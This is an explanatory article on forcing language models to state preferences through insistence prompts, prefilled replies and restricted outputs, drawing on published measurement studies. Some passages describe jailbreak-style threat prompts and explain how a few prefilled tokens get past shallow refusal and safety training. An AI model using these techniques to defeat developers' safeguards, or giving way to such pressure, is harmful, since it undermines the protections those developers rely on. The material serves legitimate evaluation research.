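# Forcing language models to state a preference: prefilled replies, restricted outputs and insistent prompts

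## Why chat models decline to state a preference, and how an answer can be forced

Chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, often reply that they have no preference when asked what they prefer. Researchers who study these models' preferences, values and opinions therefore use forced-choice elicitation, a family of methods for getting a model to pick one of several listed options when it would ordinarily pick none. These methods remove or discourage every other reply, and the resulting choice is called a forced answer. What a forced answer reveals about the model is disputed.

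In a typical case, invented here as an example, a user asks a chat model whether it would rather translate a short poem or proofread a rental contract. The model replies that, as an AI, it has no personal preferences and will gladly help with either. The user repeats the question and adds that the only acceptable reply is the name of one task. The model then names the poem, although the two tasks have not changed. A researcher who controls the raw input can get the same result without the extra instruction by starting the model's reply with "I would choose the" and letting the model finish the sentence.

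### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, usually by a random draw that follows those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the text before the reply and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

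p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁).

The probability of each token depends on all the earlier tokens, including the opening of the reply. A denial is likely to follow "As an AI, I", and the name of a task is unlikely to. The reverse is true after "I would choose the", because hardly anything except the name of a task would be fluent English there.

A conversation reaches the model as one long text. A fixed format, the chat template, marks each message as the user's, the model's or the system message, which holds the application developer's standing instructions. The model's part of the text is called the assistant turn, and the model continues whatever is already written there. Normally the turn is empty and the model writes from the first word. If someone else has already written four words there, the model computes the fifth the same way it would after four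 words of its own, and an ordinary template has no marker for who wrote them. Many current models also write reasoning before the visible reply, so the first token of the turn may be far from the first token of the answer.

### Where disclaimers come from

A disclaimer is a trained reply that denies having preferences or opinions, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, most of it by people, and people who are asked which of two things they would rather do generally say. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good replies, and afterwards reward the replies that human raters or other models score well. If the examples and the rewards favour disclaimers, the openings that lead into a disclaimer become likely after any question about what the model wants.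 (The web now holds a great many copied chatbot replies, so a newer model can also pick up the phrase before post-training begins.)

Such training makes the disclaimer more likely whether or not the model consistently leans towards one of the options, so a disclaimer is weak evidence that the model has no leaning. Similarly, if a developer had trained a model to say it loves poetry, the statement would be weak evidence that it does.

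The effect is probably uneven across subjects. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether models notice text that others have put into their turn. It gives political preferences as a case where the assistant persona, the character a model has learned to present, may determine the reply by itself. To avoid this, the researchers generated 1,527 low-stakes, two-option questions and kept for each model only those on which its preference was stable.

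### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and these documents partly explain how a model responds to a question about its preferences. OpenAI released the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and announced a reorganised version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

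When asked for an opinion, a model following OpenAI's Model Spec should approach the question objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style but keeps some stronger defaults, including this one. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) already called for thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, without promoting any agenda.

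This default does not require a model to deny that it has views. The model can approach a question objectively by laying out the considerations on each side or by saying which way the evidence points. Users can also override the default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter commentary on the revision, explains that a user can explicitly override OpenAI's user-level principles, and that even implicit cues can override weaker guidelines. An instruction that the model must choose looks rather like an explicit request of this kind. A model that then names the poem may be doing what OpenAI intends, so its compliance does not show that the instruction overcame a barrier. However, asking a model to argue from some perspective is different from asking what it prefers. If the model reads the instruction as the first kind of request, its answer is closer to playing a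 role than to reporting a preference.

Recommendations are similarly ambiguous. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the revised Spec in which the model helps a user compare job offers. The model may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. It can then rank two offers by the user's preferences without stating any of its own. A question like "which is better?" can be read as a request for this kind of ranking, so a forced answer may be advice rather than a statement of the model's own preference.

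*James Diacoumis's Shortform*, an undated forum post, welcomes a change to OpenAI's Spec that encourages the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious, where it had previously denied it categorically. Diacoumis argues that the uncertainty fits what anyone currently knows, and that if a model were conscious, training it to always deny its experience would be a serious wrong. Consciousness and preference are separate matters, since a system could favour one task over another without feeling anything, but many disclaimers deny that the model has preferences on the grounds that it has no inner life. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the update of August 18, 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

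Anthropic's document for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on January 21, 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI lays down principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic writes that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and in its outline of the constitution it promises high standards of honesty. Claude would fall short of those standards if it invented a preference to please the user or denied one that it had.

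A confident denial that Claude has preferences would also go further than Anthropic does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that the company entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". This does not commit Anthropic to saying that Claude has preferences, but a blanket "I am only a program and want nothing" is hard to reconcile with the company's stated uncertainty.

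All of this describes intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, finds significant gaps between promised and actual behaviour. Nobody can therefore tell from the documents how often a given model will decline to choose. The rate has to be measured for each model, and it changes as developers retrain.

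### Kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is any reply that picks none of the listed options. There are many kinds, and they have different implications for what happens when a researcher forces a choice. The example of the poem and the contract can illustrate all of them.

In a disclaimer, the model denies that it can have preferences. Because this reply is about the model rather than the options, it would be the same for almost any pair of tasks. In a refusal, the model declines to take part, for instance because it treats the question as inappropriate or one of the options as harmful. It may still have a definite preference. A model that declines to choose between helping with a fraud and helping with a burglary might reliably pick one of them under pressure. In a both-sides answer, the model gives the case for the poem and the case for the contract without saying how it weighs them.

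The remaining two are claims about the ranking itself. The model may state that the tasks are equally good (indifference) or that it cannot rank them against each other (incomparability). Either could be accurate. If the model is accurately reporting indifference, forcing a choice replaces a correct answer with an arbitrary one. Forcing a choice after a disclaimer, however, may reveal something that the disclaimer hid.

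Real replies are hard to sort into these kinds, since a single reply can open with a disclaimer, present both sides and end with "it depends on you". The wording of a reply also doesn't reliably show why the model gave it, because post-training can teach a model to say "both are equally interesting to me" as easily as "I have no preferences".

### Telling indifference from incomparability

Someone who says "I don't mind" may be indifferent between two options or may find them incomparable. If they are indifferent, they value the options equally, so a small improvement to either would decide the choice. If they find the options incomparable, they have no ranking of the two, so a small improvement to one might not decide it.

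The test has three steps. The researcher first asks about the poem (A) and the contract (B) and finds no preference. Next comes an improved version of one option, say the same poem in clean type where the original was a slightly blurred scan (A⁺), and a check that the model prefers A⁺ to A. The last step is to offer A⁺ against B. If A and B were exactly equal in value, then whatever beats A must also beat B:

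A⁺ ≻ A and A ~ B together imply A⁺ ≻ B,

where ≻ stands for "is preferred to" and ~ for "is exactly as good as". If the model now chooses the clean poem, the result fits indifference. If it still has no preference between the clean poem and the contract, the two cannot have been exactly equal to begin with, and incomparability becomes a candidate. People show this pattern with large and unlike goods. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music usually stays torn when the law firm adds fifty dollars to the salary, although she would certainly take the fifty dollars if the choice were between two otherwise identical law firms.

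The improvement has to be small, because a large one can settle the choice even between options that the chooser could not rank before. It should also be applied to each option in turn. Suppose the model prefers the contract, but too slightly for the first question to detect. The improved poem may then only match the contract, which looks like incomparability, but an improved contract would win clearly and reveal the preference. A harder objection is that the model may value A and B on a single scale but read the scale badly. Checking A⁺ against A helps, since it shows that the model can detect the improvement, but it does not remove the doubt, because two versions of one poem are easier to compare than a poem and a contract.

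The test still works when the model has to choose every time, provided the researcher asks often enough to measure how the choices split. Suppose the forced answers divide evenly between the poem and the contract. When the clean poem replaces the original, it should take nearly all the choices if the model is indifferent, but the split may hardly change if the two tasks are incomparable. A single forced answer can't distinguish these cases, because it only names one task.

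### Where force can be applied

A researcher can intervene at three places in the formula for the probability of a reply. One is x, the text before the reply. An insistence prompt changes x by adding an instruction, in the user or system message, that the model must choose one option. This makes openings that lead to a choice more likely, but the model can still write a disclaimer.

The researcher can also prefill the reply, which means writing the first few tokens of the assistant turn and leaving the model to supply the rest. The prefill "I would choose the" commits the model to choosing but favours neither task. If the prefill goes on to praise the poem, it also pushes the model towards choosing the poem.

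The third is the set of tokens the model can output. In constrained decoding, the program gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format, so only the listed options can appear. A researcher can also generate no text and take the option label with the highest first-token probability as the answer, even if the model would almost certainly have started its reply with "As an AI".

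Each of the three methods gives the researcher the name of a task, but the researcher still has to ask whether the model had that preference before it was forced to answer. The answer may express a disposition, an existing tendency to favour one option that shows up across methods and situations. Or it may be an artifact, which the method produced and which is absent without it. The model in the opening example named the poem, which the question also listed first. If it names the contract when the order is reversed, it was choosing whichever task came first.

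## Instructions that insist on a choice

Anyone with a chat window can write an insistence prompt. It can work because developers who reward a model for giving disclaimers also reward it for following users' instructions, including small requests about form such as "answer in one word". When a question about preferences ends with an order to pick one task, the habits of disclaiming and following instructions conflict, because they favour different first words for the reply. The same instruction can succeed with one model and fail with another, depending on how strongly the developer trained each habit.

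Insisting on a choice depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, as results from base models show. These models have been trained to predict text and have had no further training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of short written scenarios, using a prompt that tells the model to respond with only a number. Base models gave unusable answers significantly more often than chat models did. They often ignored the format and kept writing, and they also tended to list several answer options. The chat models gave few unusable answers, a few of them refusals in which the model said that it could not, for example, make a hiring decision. Since base models had more trouble giving a usable answer despite having no post-training in disclaimers, a model won't necessarily make a choice just because it doesn't give a disclaimer.

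An insistence prompt may do no more than remove the non-answers, or it may also change which option the model favours. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a researcher asks a model a hundred times about the poem and the contract without insisting. The model names the poem six times and the contract four times, and otherwise gives a disclaimer. If insistence only removes the non-answers, the forced answers should divide in the same proportion:

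P(poem | insistence) = P(poem) / (P(poem) + P(contract)) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6.

If the forced answers instead favour the contract by 70 to 30, the instruction has probably changed the choice. But ten unforced answers are too few for a firm estimate, and the comparison is impossible for a model that chooses only when someone insists. Matching splits would not prove that the model has a disposition, because a habit of picking the first option could produce the same split in both conditions.

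### Forms of insistence

The mildest instructions restrict only the format of the reply. "Only answer with the label" does not mention preferences, but it leaves no room for a disclaimer. A stronger instruction says that the model has to pick one of the options. The hypothetical question "If you had to choose, which would it be?" commits the model to less. A person with no preference can still say what they would choose if they had to, so a model can answer the question without contradicting its disclaimer.

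Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed twelve articles that had given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about political views. Ten of the twelve used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the listed answers. The wording varied. One team told ChatGPT "I don't want any details on how you choose the option". Another described its prompt as giving the model the freedom to show its inherent biases. Some of the articles did not print the exact instruction, so nobody can repeat those tests precisely.

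Limiting the length of a reply is a less obvious way to force a choice. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests, every prompt asks for a one-word reply such as "Yes" or "No". This was partly to imitate human surveys and partly to make the replies easy to process. Researchers can also set a limit in the software, which cuts off the reply at a certain length without telling the model. According to the review by Röttger and colleagues, David Rozado's 2024 test of 24 models capped replies at 100 tokens. That is enough for a label but can cut short a long discussion of both sides.

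Rozado also repeated each question up to ten times until he got a valid answer. Retrying can cause a rare reply to be recorded as if it were the model's usual answer. A model that declines nine times out of ten still has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of making at least one choice in ten attempts. When all ten attempts failed, Rozado picked an answer at random, which provides no information about the model.

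A prompt can insist on a choice without listing labels to choose from. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for advice on 2,262 everyday dilemmas and told them to commit to a single course of action. They treat this instruction as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear recommendation. The models answered in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of two possible actions. Even on dilemmas where human raters were evenly divided, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its 20 replies on average. This shows that the answers are stable when the same prompt is repeated, but they might still change with a different prompt.

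### Five levels of force on the Political Compass Test

Röttger and colleagues systematically varied the prompt in an experiment from January 2024. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of how differently models respond to the same insistence. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers put all 62 to ten models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, the related model Zephyr, and two versions each of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the software to always take the most probable token, so each prompt produced one fixed reply.

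The prompts had five levels of force:

1. No added instruction.
2. "Only answer with the label."
3. The level 2 instruction, preceded by a statement that the model has to pick one of the four answers.
4. As level 3, with "or I will lose my job" added to the obligation.
5. As level 4, with "and my grandmother will die" added as well.

The threats in levels 4 and 5 imitate jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Because models are trained to avoid harm, some jailbreaks work by making a refusal look like the harmful choice.

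Röttger and colleagues counted an answer as valid only if the model picked a single option. At level 1, Zephyr, the older GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4 gave no valid answers, and the newer GPT-3.5 gave one. The share of propositions that Llama 2 answered validly ranged from 6.5% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the middle-sized one. The two Mistral models had the highest shares, 75.8% and 71.0%.

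Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model, to see what the models had written instead. In 95% of them the model gave a disclaimer, stressing that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were refusals to answer. Most replies also discussed the proposition. In 63% the model gave arguments for both sides, and in 22% it argued for one side only, even though it had picked no option. A researcher who codes all of these replies as missing discards the evidence that some of them leaned one way.

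More force did not reliably produce more answers. Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers at any level. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under any forcing instruction, and the older version complied more as the force increased. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions at levels 2 and 3 but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt threatened bad consequences. Perhaps the threat made a harmless survey question look like an attempt at manipulation, but the experiment did not test this. Zephyr and the newer Mistral responded best to the mildest instruction. The older Mistral gave a valid answer to every proposition at every level from 2 to 5.

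Since compliance varied so much, a ranking of models by their forced answers partly reflects which models follow the instruction to choose. Two models that lean the same way on every proposition could score very differently if one answers all 62 and the other answers only the 20 least sensitive for it. The results for the five levels are also shares of valid answers, so they don't show whether a model that chose at several levels picked the same option each time. Röttger and colleagues go further and conclude that a side picked only under force is no basis for claims about the model.

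### Variation that comes from the wording

Some of the instability in the experiment came from the wording of the question, not the force of the instruction. Röttger and colleagues took the two models that complied best, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5, and kept the instruction at level 4. They changed only the opening question, using ten versions with practically the same meaning, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition". Across these versions, Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

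These reversals affected the overall scores. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to state its opinion of the propositions instead of how it "perceives" them, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). The first number runs from economic left to right and the second from libertarian to authoritarian. For both models, the two most distant positions were further apart than the test's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, and Mistral never switched sides on 48 of the 62 propositions. The forced answers were therefore partly stable, but a researcher could identify the stable part only by varying the wording.

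A further experiment dropped the list of options. The models had to write a blog post, speak on a podcast or answer a reporter in the street, again in ten versions, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

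The free-text prompts also asked for a clear stance, so the comparison is between a forced label and a forced essay. The one-way pattern makes it unlikely that the models had about twenty separate changes of opinion. A simpler explanation, which Röttger and colleagues mention as a possibility, is that the models generally disagree more in free text. In a sample of 200 texts that they checked by hand, 79% disagreed with the proposition. They report that the free-text answers were mostly further to the right and more libertarian, but if the models just disagreed more, the political direction of the shift depends on how the test words its propositions.

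Other researchers have found smaller or different effects of format. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, Moore and colleagues observed relatively consistent answers across multiple-choice and open-ended formats, while Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment effects without a fixed list of options. The order and labels of the options can also affect answers. Nobody can therefore say in general how far, or in which direction, a forced format moves an answer.

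### How often newer models decline

Chat models now answer many value questions without much pressure. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave ten recent models questions from the European Social Survey, which covers trust, politics, gender equality, climate change and personal values. They asked each model every question 20 times. The prompt asked for a whole number on a labelled scale, a weak form of the level 2 instruction, but did not insist on a choice. The table lists how often the models declined or gave an invalid answer.

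| Model | Declined or invalid |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% |

The rate fell by more than half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, so one release's rate is a poor guide to the next. The models tended to decline the same questions, mostly ones about controversial topics or specific institutions. Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in any of its 20 attempts at five of the 53 question wordings.

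These rates look much lower than those from 2024, but the two surveys differ in how a model can avoid taking a side. Many of the European questions have a scale with a midpoint, so a model can choose 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The Political Compass Test has no such option. Wightman and colleagues note that Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 tend to answer at the midpoint, so Mistral Large may have given many neutral answers despite its refusal rate of 0.8%.

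Refusal rates are far higher on a divisive issue in ordinary conversation. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them the user first revealed an opinion, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted any reply in which the model gave no view of its own as a refusal, even if it set out both sides. Over all three turns, GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its replies about abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 76%, Mistral Small 3.2 in 78%, Grok 4.3 in 85% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 92%. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position in 900 replies. It first gave long accounts of both sides and, when pressed, said that the question has no objective answer.

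Whether models answered depended heavily on the subject. When users who had talked about pineapple on pizza asked whether it belongs there, GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok declined at most 1% of the time. However, all six models moved their answers towards the user's taste. Grok moved most, by more than four points on a ten-point scale for each step from dislike to no strong view to liking. The user's identity could also affect whether a model answered. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. When an insistent prompt follows a long conversation, the model has therefore already adapted to the user.

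### Reasoning before the forced answer

A demand for only a label also stops the model from writing out considerations first. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of allowing this, using a survey on 20 topics, from abortion and immigration to sports and lifestyle, with 12 to 38 questions per topic. Every question had an option labelled "Refused", so the models could decline without breaking the format. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered each question five times in three conditions. In the first, the prompt demanded a single letter and prohibited explanation. In the second, it asked for written reasoning and then the letter. In the third, the model saw its earlier reasoning and answer and could change its answer.

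The researchers gave each answer a value p between −1 and 1, with the two extremes of agreement at the ends and a neutral answer at 0. Their non-neutrality index is the average of |p|, the distance from neutral, over all answers, and it counts a refusal as 0. A second measure, reliability, compares the five answers to the same question:

reliability = 1 − (average of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs of answers) / 2.

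The measure equals 1 if the model gives the same answer every time. To calculate it, the researchers placed refusals off the line between agreement and disagreement, at an equal distance from both, so that a change from "neutral" to "refused" also counts.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering instead of giving only a letter, GPT-4o's non-neutrality rose from 0.45 to 0.64, GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.43 to 0.57 and Qwen's from 0.36 to 0.54. Non-neutrality fell for four models, including Llama 3.3, which went from 0.79 to 0.69. The models' scores also moved closer together, ranging from 0.36 to 0.79 with letters only and from 0.44 to 0.69 with reasoning. Reliability fell slightly in nine of the ten models, for instance from 0.92 to 0.90 in GPT-4o and from 0.99 to 0.96 in Llama 3.3, so a model's answers can look more stable when it gives only a letter than when it reasons first.

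The index may have risen for the GPT models without their opinions becoming more extreme. They chose "Refused" more than any other models in the letter-only condition, and much less once they reasoned. Because a refusal counts as 0, replacing refusals with ordinary answers is enough to raise the index. A model that refuses half the questions and strongly agrees with the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that mildly agrees with all of them. The prompts also differed in their worked examples. The reasoning prompt included a short argument that ended in support for a moderate tax increase on high incomes, which may have encouraged the models to argue their way to a position.

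Written reasoning can also show how a disclaimer turns into a choice. In one published example, Llama 3.3 first replied that it was extremely concerned about AI systems using its personal data, explaining that it was answering from a human standpoint. When asked to reconsider, it reasoned that a digital assistant has no personal data and no concerns, and switched to "Not at all concerned". The survey scores both answers as strong positions at opposite ends of the scale, but the second was a disclaimer, even though the model could have chosen "Refused". A researcher who saw only the answer letters would have recorded a complete reversal of opinion about privacy.

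Kour and colleagues used a prompt to make ordinary chat models reason. Many newer models are trained to reason before every reply, and the effect on their non-answers may be different. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which repeats four opinion studies first run with people, four of the five reasoning models failed to respond to at least two of the studies. However, those models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. The European survey allows a cleaner comparison because it ran the same model, Mistral Medium 3.5, at two reasoning settings. The higher setting raised the refusal rate by only 1.7 percentage points. For any model that reasons first, the instruction "only answer with the label" shortens the visible reply but does not recreate the letter-only condition, because the model may have written several paragraphs before the letter.

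## Starting the model's reply for it

Even when a prompt firmly insists on a choice, the model can start its reply with a disclaimer. With a prefill, the researcher writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there.

### From the request to the answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "Would you rather have tea or coffee?" Ordinarily, the text the model receives ends with the marker that opens the assistant turn. To prefill the reply, the researcher adds a few words after this marker, such as "I would choose", and leaves out the marker that would close the turn. The model then continues the unfinished sentence, for example with "tea, because it is gentler in the evening". The researcher joins the two pieces to form the full reply.

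Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that the model treats the inserted text as its own earlier output. Some models may still detect that the words are unlike their own.

Because the reply has already begun, it can no longer open with "As an AI". The model can still avoid choosing later in the sentence, for example by continuing "I would choose" with "neither, since I don't drink anything". A prefill makes a choice likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the researcher still has to count the non-answers.

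### How a prefill changes the probabilities

Without a prefill, the model can arrive at "tea" through many different openings. The probability of tea is a sum over all of them:

P(tea | question) = Σₒ P(o | question) · P(tea | question, o),

where o stands for an opening. A prefill f leaves only one opening, so the researcher measures P(tea | question, f) instead. This is the share of tea among those of the model's replies that would begin with exactly the inserted words. The two quantities can be far apart, as an invented model with three openings shows.

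| Opening | Share of replies | Then picks tea | Then picks coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As an AI" | 90% | 2% | 3% |
| "I'd go with" | 8% | 25% | 75% |
| "I would choose" | 2% | 60% | 40% |

Without a prefill, this model picks tea in 5% of its replies (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.60) and coffee in 9.5%. When it chooses, it picks coffee about 66% of the time. With the prefill "I would choose", it picks tea 60% of the time. The inserted words favour neither drink, but they reverse the majority. Most of the coffee choices came after "I'd go with", and the prefill removed that opening along with the disclaimer.

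It also matters how likely the model was to start its reply that way. Reward-based post-training works largely on replies the model writes itself, so it can do little to shape what follows an opening the model almost never uses. The continuation may then depend more on the earlier training on human text, where people readily say what they would like to drink. If so, the prefilled answer is closer to what people tend to write after "I would choose" than to anything the assistant would say unprompted. A researcher with access to the probabilities can check how likely the prefill was, and anyone who can prefill can try several neutral openings to see whether the model chooses tea after each one.

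### How much of the answer is already written

Prefills vary in how much of the choice they leave to the model, from all of it to almost none. The table shows the main variants applied to the question about tea and coffee.

| Variant | Inserted text | Already settled | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label stem | "Answer:" | An answer should follow | Which drink, and whether to pick one |
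| Neutral prefill | "I would choose" | The model is choosing for itself | Which drink |
| Leading prefill that argues | "Coffee keeps me awake, so I would choose" | A reason to avoid coffee | Whether to follow the reason |
| Leading prefill that names an option | "I would choose tea because" | The drink | The explanation |
| Inserted reasoning | Unfinished private reasoning about the merits of tea | The direction of the argument | The rest of the reasoning and the whole reply |
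| Invented earlier turn | A past exchange in which the model said it prefers tea | A record of preferring tea | The whole new reply |

"Answer:" looks like the last line of a quiz question, so a model that continues it may give the option that would be correct in a quiz, even if it would choose a different one for itself. "I would choose" avoids this problem by putting the choice in the first person.

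Neutral prefills need careful wording. "I would like a nice cup of" names neither tea nor coffee, but English speakers complete it with "tea" far more often. Grammar can also rule out an option. If the choice is between an apple and a banana, a prefill that ends in "a" fits only "banana".

Leading prefills were common enough for one to appear in Anthropic's own documentation. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, illustrates the technique with a question about Claude's favourite colour. The inserted reply begins with a denial that Claude has a favourite and continues "if I had to pick, it would be green because". The developer has written both the disclaimer and the choice, and Claude only has to supply a reason for liking green. The example works as a demonstration, but a researcher who recorded "green" as Claude's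 preference would be recording a choice the developer made.

Inserting text into a model's reasoning is less direct than starting its reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Opus chooses between drinking from a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler. The researchers started its reasoning with a monologue that pointed towards the mug and stopped mid-sentence, so that Opus would continue it as its own reasoning. Opus chose the mug, but it had also preferred the mug without any insertion, so its answer can't show whether the monologue had an effect. The study therefore also includes insertions that point towards the option the model does not prefer. It also tests text placed directly in the reply and text placed in an earlier round of the conversation.

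When a model reasons before every reply, the researcher also has to decide where to put a neutral prefill. They can skip the reasoning and prefill the visible reply directly, but this tests the model in a condition it rarely works in. Or they can let the model finish reasoning and then insert "I would choose". If the model has concluded that it has no preference, as it may, the prefill contradicts its reasoning. The model could choose a different drink under each procedure, so the researcher should report which procedure they used.

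An invented earlier turn can show the model stating a preference for tea, but the model still writes all of its new reply. It can repeat the preference, correct it or open with a disclaimer. This is not strictly a prefill, but it works in a similar way by giving the model a statement, presented as its own, to be consistent with.

### Why a few words are enough

Starting the reply with "I would choose" works partly because few sentences that begin this way go on to deny that the speaker can choose. It may also work because post-training has most of its effect at the very beginning of a reply.

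The evidence for this comes from research on safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Gemma and Llama 2, before and after this training, and found that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model mainly learns to begin with a refusal, and if the reply begins differently, the training has much less influence on the rest. They argue that safety training would be harder to get around if developers protected the model's behaviour at these early positions.

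Disclaimers resemble refusals in that they often have a stock opening and come from the same stage of training. If disclaimer training is as shallow as refusal training, a neutral prefill would bypass nearly all of it. But nobody appears to have published a test of this for preference disclaimers, so it is a guess by analogy.

Such a test would be fairly simple on a model whose developer has released both the base version and the chat version. The researcher would collect replies that state a preference, such as "I would choose tea because I like the smell", and compare how probable each token is under the two versions:

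d(t) = log p_base(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p_chat(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t of the reply. A large d(t) means post-training has made that token less likely. If d(t) is large for the first few tokens and then close to zero, the training discourages the model from starting to state a preference but has little effect once it has started. If d(t) stays large throughout, the training also makes the model less likely to continue stating the preference, so a short prefill should work less well.

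The result may differ between models, because how far into a reply the training reaches depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a new form of safety training with a standard one that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies, up to position 128. Total suppression was about three times as large with the new method. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, it averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The paper gives this as the reason models trained with the new method also resist prefills better. If developers trained disclaimers in the same way, the prefill "I would choose" could stop producing choices.

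### Prefills before questions with a correct answer

The most thorough test of neutral prefills uses exam-style questions. Cappelletti and colleagues wanted to improve the first-token readout, which compares only the probabilities of the option labels and takes the highest as the answer. They identify two ways it fails. The model may put most of its probability on a token that isn't a label. Both Gemma models in the study always started with "The", as in "The correct answer is C", so the readout compared labels that neither model was about to write. Or the first token may look like a label but only begin a sentence, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

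To prevent both, the researchers inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the reply. They tested this on eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 14 benchmarks that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, stories, science, mathematics and logic. The table shows how often the most probable first token was a valid label on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It also shows the average change in the readout's accuracy across all the benchmarks.

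| Model | Valid label on MMLU, no prefill | Valid label on MMLU, prefill | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | +25.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0% | 56.4% | +14.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | +6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8% | 89.9% | +3.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | +3.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | +2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | +1.8 |

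Every model was more accurate on average with the prefill, but the prefill did not always produce a label. After "my answer is:", Phi-4's most probable next token was not a label for more than half of the MMLU questions. On Social IQa, a test of social common sense, Ministral's most probable next token was a valid label for 94.3% of the questions without the prefill and only 71.5% with it.

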